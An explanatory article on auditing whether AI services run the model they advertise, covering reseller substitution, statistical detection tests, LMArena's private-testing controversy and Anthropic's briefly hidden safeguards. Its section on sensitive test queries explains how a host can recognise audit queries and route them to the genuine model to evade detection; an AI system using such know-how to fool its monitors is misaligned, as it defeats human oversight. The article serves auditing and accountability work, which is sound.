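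A provider doesn't have to replace every answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reserves "substitution" for replacing the whole stream of answers and calls replacing a fraction of them "dilution". Let *ρ* be the share of queries that the substitute answers, so that *ρ* = 0 is honest service and *ρ* = 1 is complete substitution. (Cai and colleagues use the letter *p* for this share in one experiment and for the genuine model's share elsewhere.)

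A reseller that diverts a smaller share *ρ* of queries to a cheaper model is harder to catch, but saves less. According to the price list in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that pays these prices and sends a tenth of its GPT-6 Sol queries to Luna lowers its cost per million output tokens from $10 to $9.05. An auditor who could reliably detect any share above 10% would limit the saving to about 10%.

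### The unofficial resale market

Regional restrictions create another opening, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access to their models in China and people there buy it from resellers. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Anthropic's Claude and other models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). *Is This "Easy Money" Business About to Go Cold?* (China Newsweek, 2026) describes resellers who pool accounts bought or registered in bulk and charge a tenth of the official price or less. One operator said starting such a business costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan.

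Swapping models is only one way these businesses make money. A lawyer interviewed by China Newsweek also listed reselling free credits, overstating token use, and selling customers' conversations as training data. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers pass off low-end models as high-end ones, but it did not say how many do.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem among what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where their access comes from. (An API is an interface through which programs send queries.) Starting from code published with papers at two conferences in 2024, they found 17 such services in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15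 of the 17. If one of these services swapped the model, a paper that relied on the service may have reported results for the wrong model.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three of the more popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service). They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official service did.

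| What the failing endpoint matched | Number | Advertised model |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 (twice), GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat |
| A version without step-by-step reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner (twice) |
| A different release in the same family | 3 | Gemini-2.0-flash (twice), DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger model in the same family | 2 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini |

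Only the substitutions in the first two rows look like simple attempts to save money. A reseller gains little by serving GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, unless its accounts happen to provide GPT-5. The tool may also have confused closely related models. In a trial on models whose identity the researchers knew, it wrongly failed endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and accepted substitutes 5% of the time, but the trial covered only three kinds of swap.

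Even the first row isn't certain. The two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the real model on standard tests. That seems unlikely for such a small model on such difficult problems, so the fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have sent different queries to different models. The case of GPT-4o-mini is more convincing. One service's version matched Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B itself scores almost as well as GPT-4o-mini on a test of graduate-level science (42.9% against 44.6%) but much worse on AIME (3.3% against 14.4%), and the service's accuracy also dropped sharply on AIME.

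The paper's most striking result is on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three endpoints passed the fingerprint check, so the drop is not evidence that the resellers substituted another model. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, but they could not confirm this. The near-identical scores suggest that the resellers had a common supplier, or at least mishandled the queries in the same way.

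Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of finding. Divergence means a service behaves differently from the official one, for whatever reason, as with Gemini-2.5-flash. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat the match as support rather than proof. If the service also sells the endpoint under the original model's name, they call this a "deceptive model claim". The term describes a mismatch between the advertisement and the evidence. It leaves open what the operator knew or intended, because a supplier may have deceived the reseller.

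Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, although with so few endpoints they could have detected only a strong one. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for a model that it sold as GPT-4o-mini but that matched Qwen2.5-7B.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Cai and colleagues state the detection problem as a hypothesis test. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer *y* to query *x*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the service does. The auditor has to decide between

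*H*<sub>0</sub>: *Q*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) for every query *x* of the kind being tested, and

*H*<sub>1</sub>: *Q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *P*(*y*|*x*) for some such *x*.

If the provider mixes in a substitute with answer probabilities *P*′, then *Q* = (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρP*′. The auditor can't see these probabilities directly, so it has to compare samples of *Q* from the service with samples of *P* from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service or a copy of the model that the auditor runs. A good test has a low false-alarm rate, which is the chance of flagging an honest service, and high power, which is the chance of flagging a dishonest one.

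One approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to identify which model wrote a text from its style. Earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. Cai and colleagues tried it on lower-precision copies. They made two 8-bit versions of each of four models and trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

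Asking the model for its name is simpler but works no better. In the same study, models often gave their family and developer correctly, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt. When the researchers told three other models that they were Llama, made by Meta, most answers followed the instruction, though occasionally one did not, such as an answer naming Mistral AI as the developer.

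Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test that looks at whole collections of answers. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that an auditor can estimate from samples. The auditor chooses a measure *k* of how similar two answers are, and computes

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

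Here *y* and *y*′ are independent answers from the advertised model, *z* and *z*′ are independent answers from the service, and E means the average. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel.

Suppose the auditor asks for a colour. The advertised model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Let *k* be 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The average of *k* is then the probability that the answers match: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two answers from the model, 0.5 for two from the service, and 0.5 for one from each. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues let *k* be the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token.

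Even two samples from the same model will be some distance apart by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can repeatedly pool the answers from both sources, split them at random into two new groups and compute the distance between the groups. If the original distance is larger than 95% of these distances, the auditor rejects *H*<sub>0</sub>, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against lower-precision copies and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to text). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some of them differed more than a different model would have.

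Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit copies stayed below 20%, even when the copy answered every query. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit copies, so the result seems to depend on the models and the details of the experiment. The test worked better on a larger model, but when the 8-bit copy supplied only 20% of the answers and the genuine model supplied the rest, its power fell to about 5%, no higher than the false-alarm rate.

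Mixing is so effective because, under this formula, substituting a share *ρ* of the answers reduces the distance to *ρ*² times its value under full substitution. If the service in the colour example uses the substitute for a tenth of its queries, it answers "red" 77% of the time, and the distance falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. The auditor then needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution.

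*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes a test that asks five simple questions 50 times each, with a fixed set of options for each question, such as numbers or colours. The answers are very short, which makes this many samples affordable. When asked to choose at random, models favour some options over others, and these biases differ even within a model family. The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 recent models as another. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. All of these swaps replaced one model with a different one, which is easier to detect than substituting a lower-precision copy of the same model.

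An auditor can also use the same answers to estimate what share of queries a provider sends to the substitute model. If the advertised model picks the number 7 60% of the time and the substitute picks it 10% of the time, a service that picks it 50% of the time is probably using the substitute for a fifth of its queries, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. This estimate applies only to the audit's own queries, so it will understate the overall share if the provider uses the substitute less often on questions of this type.

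An auditor can learn more from token log-probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of a few of these along with the text. Even a small change to the weights shifts the numbers, often without changing any words. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that relies on software alone, but it has several weaknesses:

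- The numbers vary somewhat with the host's hardware and software, even when the model is the same.
- The auditor needs a reference copy of the model, which rules out most proprietary models.
- Many services don't return the numbers. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none, and the others could stop at any time.
- A provider that recognises an audit query can return genuine numbers for that query alone.

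A related method, the rank-based uniformity test, requires probabilities only from the auditor's own copy of the model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then scores them all with the local copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. Service answers that cluster at one end of the ranking suggest a different model.

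Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers is reliable against a determined provider. They see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which model ran. However, providers have to agree to use them.

### Honest hosts also differ from one another

A test for any difference will also flag many honest hosts, because two hosts can run the same weights and still produce different text. They may use different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Hosts may also exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. The software that runs the model can also affect the text, and Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tried to isolate its effect by running the same five models on five programs. Even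 with randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues found that commercial hosts' answers to 100 queries never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. Some of the eleven endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged may therefore belong to honest hosts.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to tolerate these differences. They start from the observation that an honest host's settings shift all of its answers in much the same way, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and scores the answers with a local copy of the advertised model. The score is

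*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>t</sub>²).

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. The surprisal *s*<sub>t</sub> is the negative logarithm of the probability the local copy gives token *t*, so it is large for unlikely tokens. *H*<sub>t</sub> and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² are the mean and variance the surprisal would have if the local copy had chosen the token. An answer typical of the advertised model scores around 0, and a score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

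All of these quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by an honest host's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

To set a threshold for how many answers can stand out before an audit fails, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits with a local copy under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which came to between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. A host that substitutes 10% of its answers puts about 20 foreign ones in the batch, so fewer than half of them need to stand out to exceed the threshold.

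The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints they had classified as honest, all serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any of them was 0.069, and most were far lower. They then simulated dishonest hosts by mixing real answers from other models with answers from the advertised one, in 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request type. With 200 queries and 10% substitution, the probability of detecting the substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16. The researchers also adapted the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same configurations, but these versions detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

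In the three remaining settings, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, and the power was 0.33, 0.42 and 0.00. Doubling the number of queries raised the first two to 0.62 and 0.71 but left the third at 0.00. A host that keeps serving the previous release to some customers might therefore go undetected.

The results also depend on which configurations the auditor considers legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings out of that set, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. They excluded one host from the group of 26 because it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though it may well have been serving the right model.

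The test counts 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model as legitimate and, as expected, flagged 4-bit Qwen endpoints in at most 0.3% of audits. A customer who has paid for full precision would consider a 4-bit copy a substitution, so the auditor needs to know what the provider promised before choosing what to tolerate. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't check a reseller's claim to be serving GPT or Claude.

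### Sensitive test queries are easier to recognise

An auditor can also try to detect small changes with few queries by choosing queries whose answers are especially likely to change if someone modifies the model. But Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the more sensitive these queries are compared with ordinary ones, the easier it is for a host to tell them apart. A host that recognises them can send them to the original model.

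Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the answer to query *x* changes when someone modifies the model, given some range of possible modifications. The sensitivity gap *D* is the average of *s*(*x*) over the auditor's test queries minus its average over ordinary queries. To measure how well a host can separate the two groups, the theorem uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of test queries that the host recognises, and the share of ordinary queries that it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The theorem states that

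best possible balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |*D*|)/2.

The total variation distance between two distributions of queries is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of queries. Because *s*(*x*) always lies between 0 and 1, its average can't differ between the two distributions by more than this distance, so the distance is at least |*D*|. By a standard result in statistics, the best balanced accuracy for separating two distributions is (1 + their total variation distance)/2. It is therefore at least (1 + |*D*|)/2, which proves the theorem.

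Hoque and colleagues measured *D* for five published ways of constructing test queries. With the most sensitive method, modifying the model changed the answers to 49.4% of test queries but only 7.1% of ordinary ones, a gap of *D* = 0.423. The best possible balanced accuracy in telling test queries from ordinary ones is therefore at least (1 + 0.423)/2 = 0.7115, or about 71%. A host with that accuracy might recognise 65% of the test queries while mistaking about 23% of ordinary queries for tests.

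This is a minimum, and the simulated hosts in the experiments did much better. When a host knew which method the auditor used, but not the particular queries, it recognised between 96% and 100% of the queries on average. A small sensitivity gap doesn't make queries safe from detection. One method had a gap of only 0.059, which guarantees a recognition rate of just 53%, yet the host recognised 99.8% of its queries, probably because the way the auditor constructed them left other traces.

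Special queries can lose their advantage over ordinary inputs if the host recognizes them. Suppose an auditor wants a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed answers. If the host isn't looking for tests, the auditor would need fewer than 30 queries with the most sensitive method. Against a host that knows the method, the auditor would need between about 2,600 and more than 700,000 special queries, depending on which of the five methods they used, but only 221 ordinary inputs. Special queries kept their advantage in a few cases where the host had prepared for a very different method, and in the best of these the auditor would need 66.

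The experiments used image classifiers that return only a label, so these numbers don't apply to language models. The theorem still applies to them because its proof doesn't depend on images. It suggests that auditors should judge a set of test queries by how many changes to the model it reveals after the host has tried to filter it, and that many ordinary queries may be more useful than a few clever ones. Ordinary queries also make filtering more expensive. A host that mistakes 23% of its customers' queries for tests has to run the genuine model on those queries, which reduces what it saves by cheating.

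Of the tests for language models, *API-TAIL* follows this advice most closely, because it uses ordinary prompts and asks each only once, which is much less conspicuous than asking the same five questions 50 times each. But some of its prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that a host could search. Hoque and colleagues' simulated hosts also did not use timing or account history, which could reveal that even ordinary questions are part of a test.

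## Tested versions and released versions: Llama 4 and Claude Fable 5

Hosts and resellers can swap a model without its developer's knowledge, but the developer can also give users a different model from the one that was tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a leaderboard score from a different version. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards designed to make some answers worse without telling the user. Nobody has established fraud in either case. Meta had labelled the version it tested as experimental, and Anthropic had described its safeguards in a published document.

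### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. Leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is

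P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the two models' scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. The site's software looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. It can therefore compare two models that never met, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

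The method also assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how the model performs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the site's rules for testing unreleased models broke this assumption.

### Which Maverick Meta submitted

Meta published Maverick's weights on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older chess rating system whose name people still use for LMArena's scores.) This score put Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed fine print in which Meta said it had optimized the version on LMArena "for conversationality", and the public could not download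 that version.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and adding the downloadable version to the site, according to a statement that Simon Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced on his blog. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in these contests. On 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

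The fall of thirty places may have been less serious than it sounds, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. LMArena also offers a ranking with "style control", which tries to correct for features such as length and formatting. The experimental version dropped only from second to fifth in that ranking, so those features apparently explain just part of its success with voters.

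LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, but according to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to hosts' software, which he expected to take several days to stabilise. The comparisons of honest hosts showed that such problems do occur, but they can't explain why Meta tuned one version for conversation and released another.

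As he left the company, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. His remark is evidence that the choice of versions was deliberate, but not that Meta hid the experimental version. The announcement mentioned that version, and the leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

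The label helped people choosing a model only if they noticed it and understood what it implied. Willison told The Verge that Maverick's second place had impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He said the score was worthless to him because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had also tried many versions on LMArena before the release. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues collected a sample of contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 anonymous models as Meta's and ten as Google's. Another 16 Meta models appeared on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The site let developers test models privately and did not require them to publish the scores. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta, but it adds that the provider of the 27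 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to LMArena about how seldom its own model appeared in contests. They disclose this. None of the authors saw the 27 variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

Private testing can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Each measured score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. A developer who publishes only the highest score also publishes the luckiest one. Suppose that *N* variants have the same true score *s*, and that luck shifts each measured score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of the highest measured score is

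*s* + *σe*(*N*), where *e*(*N*) = ∫ *z* · *N* · Φ(*z*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> · φ(*z*) d*z*.

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and the integral runs over all values of *z*. For *N* = 27, the formula gives 2.00, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants scores on average about two standard deviations above its true level. The chance of scoring at least that far above the true level is 2.3% for a single variant and 46% for the highest-scoring of 27.

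How many points this adds depends on the number of votes. If a model plays opponents of equal strength, its measured win rate after *n* votes has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, or about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the standard deviation of the score, *σ*, is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

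| Equally good variants | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures are much lower than those from Singh and colleagues' simulations. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while their main text reports about 50 points from testing twenty. These results are inconsistent, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objected in a published response that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants' scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. For ten variants to yield a gain of 100 points, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be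 about 65 points, roughly six times the standard deviation that chance alone produces after 1,000 votes. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the score by around 11 points, slightly less than the 14 in the table.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the two scores' margins of error overlap. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points either way, two copies of the same model will often score 17 points apart. But it doesn't answer the criticism, which is that a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several times and keeping the best result.

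Arena has a better answer in the votes cast after release, which are new draws and on average neither lucky nor unlucky. If the chosen variant had 1,000 votes when the developer picked it and gets 2,000 more afterwards, the old votes make up a third of the total and an inflation of 22 points shrinks to about 7. Discarding the old votes would remove the inflation completely. The inflation matters most in the first days after a launch, when the press and customers also pay most attention to the score.

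In practice, variants do differ in quality. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and luck is a less likely explanation for a gap that large. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer then releases that model, though "best" here means the one LMArena's voters like most. New votes would not fix a case like Maverick's, because they would only measure the experimental version more precisely. Luck alone is also unlikely to explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd, since the 38-point gap in Cohere's experiment spanned only nine models.

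Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer whose models answer through its own servers receives the prompts that LMArena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by having three variants on the site instead of one. In a separate experiment, they trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of LMArena's. Raising the share of LMArena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The researchers note that ArenaHard scores closely track LMArena's across models, but the scores could still diverge for a model trained for either test.

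### What LMArena changed

The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing version had not made this clear.

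The paper recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and allowing each developer perhaps three variants at a time, but the site adopted neither recommendation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. They can't withdraw a model once it is public and testing has begun. If a model collected votes before its release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

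Other rules deal with the problem that Maverick exposed. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer may launch a model on the site up to two weeks before general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can test the public version.

If a developer again submits a model that differs from the one it releases, the written confirmation makes it harder to claim a misunderstanding, but the site still has to detect the difference. If the model's weights are published, outsiders could run the released version and compare its answers with those on the site, using the statistical tests that researchers developed for checking hosts. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, they could only compare two services that the developer controls. The rules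 also let a developer choose a system prompt for its model on the site, so even with identical weights, voters may see different answers from those customers get with their own prompts.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners without some of those safeguards. The safeguards rely on programs called classifiers, which check whether a conversation touches on a restricted subject. If a classifier detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

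Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. In its system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, it announced "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. Its examples were systems for the first and largest stage of a model's training, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the query or steer the model's internal computations to make the answer less useful. The interventions would be "not visible to the user" (system card, quoted in Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) preserved a long excerpt from the card's original version in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

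The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people willing to break it, and Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well. These reasons support restricting the requests but don't explain why the restriction had to be invisible. Secrecy does help with enforcement, because people who don't know a safeguard has caught them have no reason to rephrase the request and try again.

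Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He called the hidden safeguards the damaging part. Some researchers accused the company of "shadowbanning" them, and one group complained that Fable's filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently on graphics processors, according to Futurism. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a laboratory worried about runaway progress should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. His proposal points to a weakness in Anthropic's position, which is that the restriction slowed down other developers but not Anthropic's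 own staff, who were using Mythos 5 in their research, as examples in the system card show.

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised in a statement to WIRED and admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and removed the original description. A changelog at the front records that Anthropic changed both the safeguards and the description.

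Under the new policy, if a classifier detects a restricted subject while someone is using Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus answers and the user sees which model did so. Programs that use the API get a refusal by default, with a code for the kind of restriction. Developers can choose to have Opus answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

### Knowing that a restriction exists and knowing when it operates

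Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the paper by Singh and colleagues, objected that with hidden safeguards, evaluators couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was unable to do a task or Anthropic had secretly blocked it. Suppose an evaluator gives the model 100 tasks in distributed training and it fails 40. If the safeguards are hidden, the evaluator can't tell how many of those tasks the model was unable to do. If the API reports that it blocked 25 of the tasks, the evaluator knows that the model attempted 75 and failed 15 of them.

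Anthropic had published the policy, which is a partial defense. The system card named the subjects affected, so a careful evaluator could have left them out or added a caveat to the results. Volkswagen's regulators had no such warning. The policy also did not involve audit manipulation in the strict sense, because an evaluator and an ordinary user who sent the same request would have received the same treatment. A test of Fable 5 would have correctly measured what its users were getting and would have been inaccurate only as a measure of what the model was able to do.

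But users can learn from a published policy only that a restriction exists. To interpret a particular answer, they need to know whether the restriction affected it. The named subjects had unclear boundaries, and classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized coverage over precision in its classifiers to launch sooner, so it evidently expected them to catch some harmless requests. A programmer whose harmless request triggered a hidden safeguard would have received a worse answer and probably blamed the model or their own instructions. They would have had no reason to complain to Anthropic, which would have heard less about its classifiers' errors.

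An evaluator could have looked for indirect signs of a hidden safeguard, such as Fable 5 beating Opus 4.8 on most programming tasks but losing to it on distributed training. But a newer model can also be worse at something for ordinary reasons. Running the same tasks on the weights without safeguards would have been more conclusive, though only Anthropic and the people it approved could do that.

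The estimate of 0.03% doesn't resolve Kapoor's objection either, because it is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with building AI models. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 74% chance of containing no affected requests, but an evaluation of a model's skill at AI research might consist almost entirely of them. The safeguard could therefore be almost undetectable in ordinary use and still distort most of the results in the one field it targets.

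Hidden safeguards can also make a company's published claims inaccurate, even when it makes them in good faith. In a launch statement quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Sessions in which a hidden safeguard weakened the answers would have counted among the 95%, because they involved no fallback. So little traffic was affected that the overall figure would barely have changed, but the performance claim would have been false for those users.

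### Scoring a model that sometimes refuses

When safeguards are visible, an evaluator can see which tasks the service blocked but still has to decide how to score them. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. The classifiers block ten, and Fable 5 solves 152 of the other 190. Opus 4.8 would solve six of the ten blocked tasks, and Mythos 5 would solve seven.

| Treatment of the ten blocked tasks | Score | What the score describes |
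|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 152 of 200 (76%) | The API with its default settings |
| Leave them out | 152 of 190 (80%) | Fable 5 on tasks that the classifiers allow |
| Let Opus 4.8 answer them | 158 of 200 (79%) | The service with fallback |
| Run them on Mythos 5 | 159 of 200 (79.5%) | The weights without the classifiers |

All four scores are legitimate, but a comparison between two models means little if the evaluator treated their blocked tasks differently. Leaving blocked tasks out is the riskiest choice because the classifiers don't block tasks at random. On a cybersecurity benchmark, they might block most of the difficult tasks, and the remaining tasks wouldn't represent the whole benchmark.

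The gap can be much larger than in this example. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus was answering the restricted requests. With a single score for "Fable 5 and Mythos 5", the public would have greatly overestimated the hacking ability of the model it was getting, or governments would have greatly underestimated the danger of the weights.

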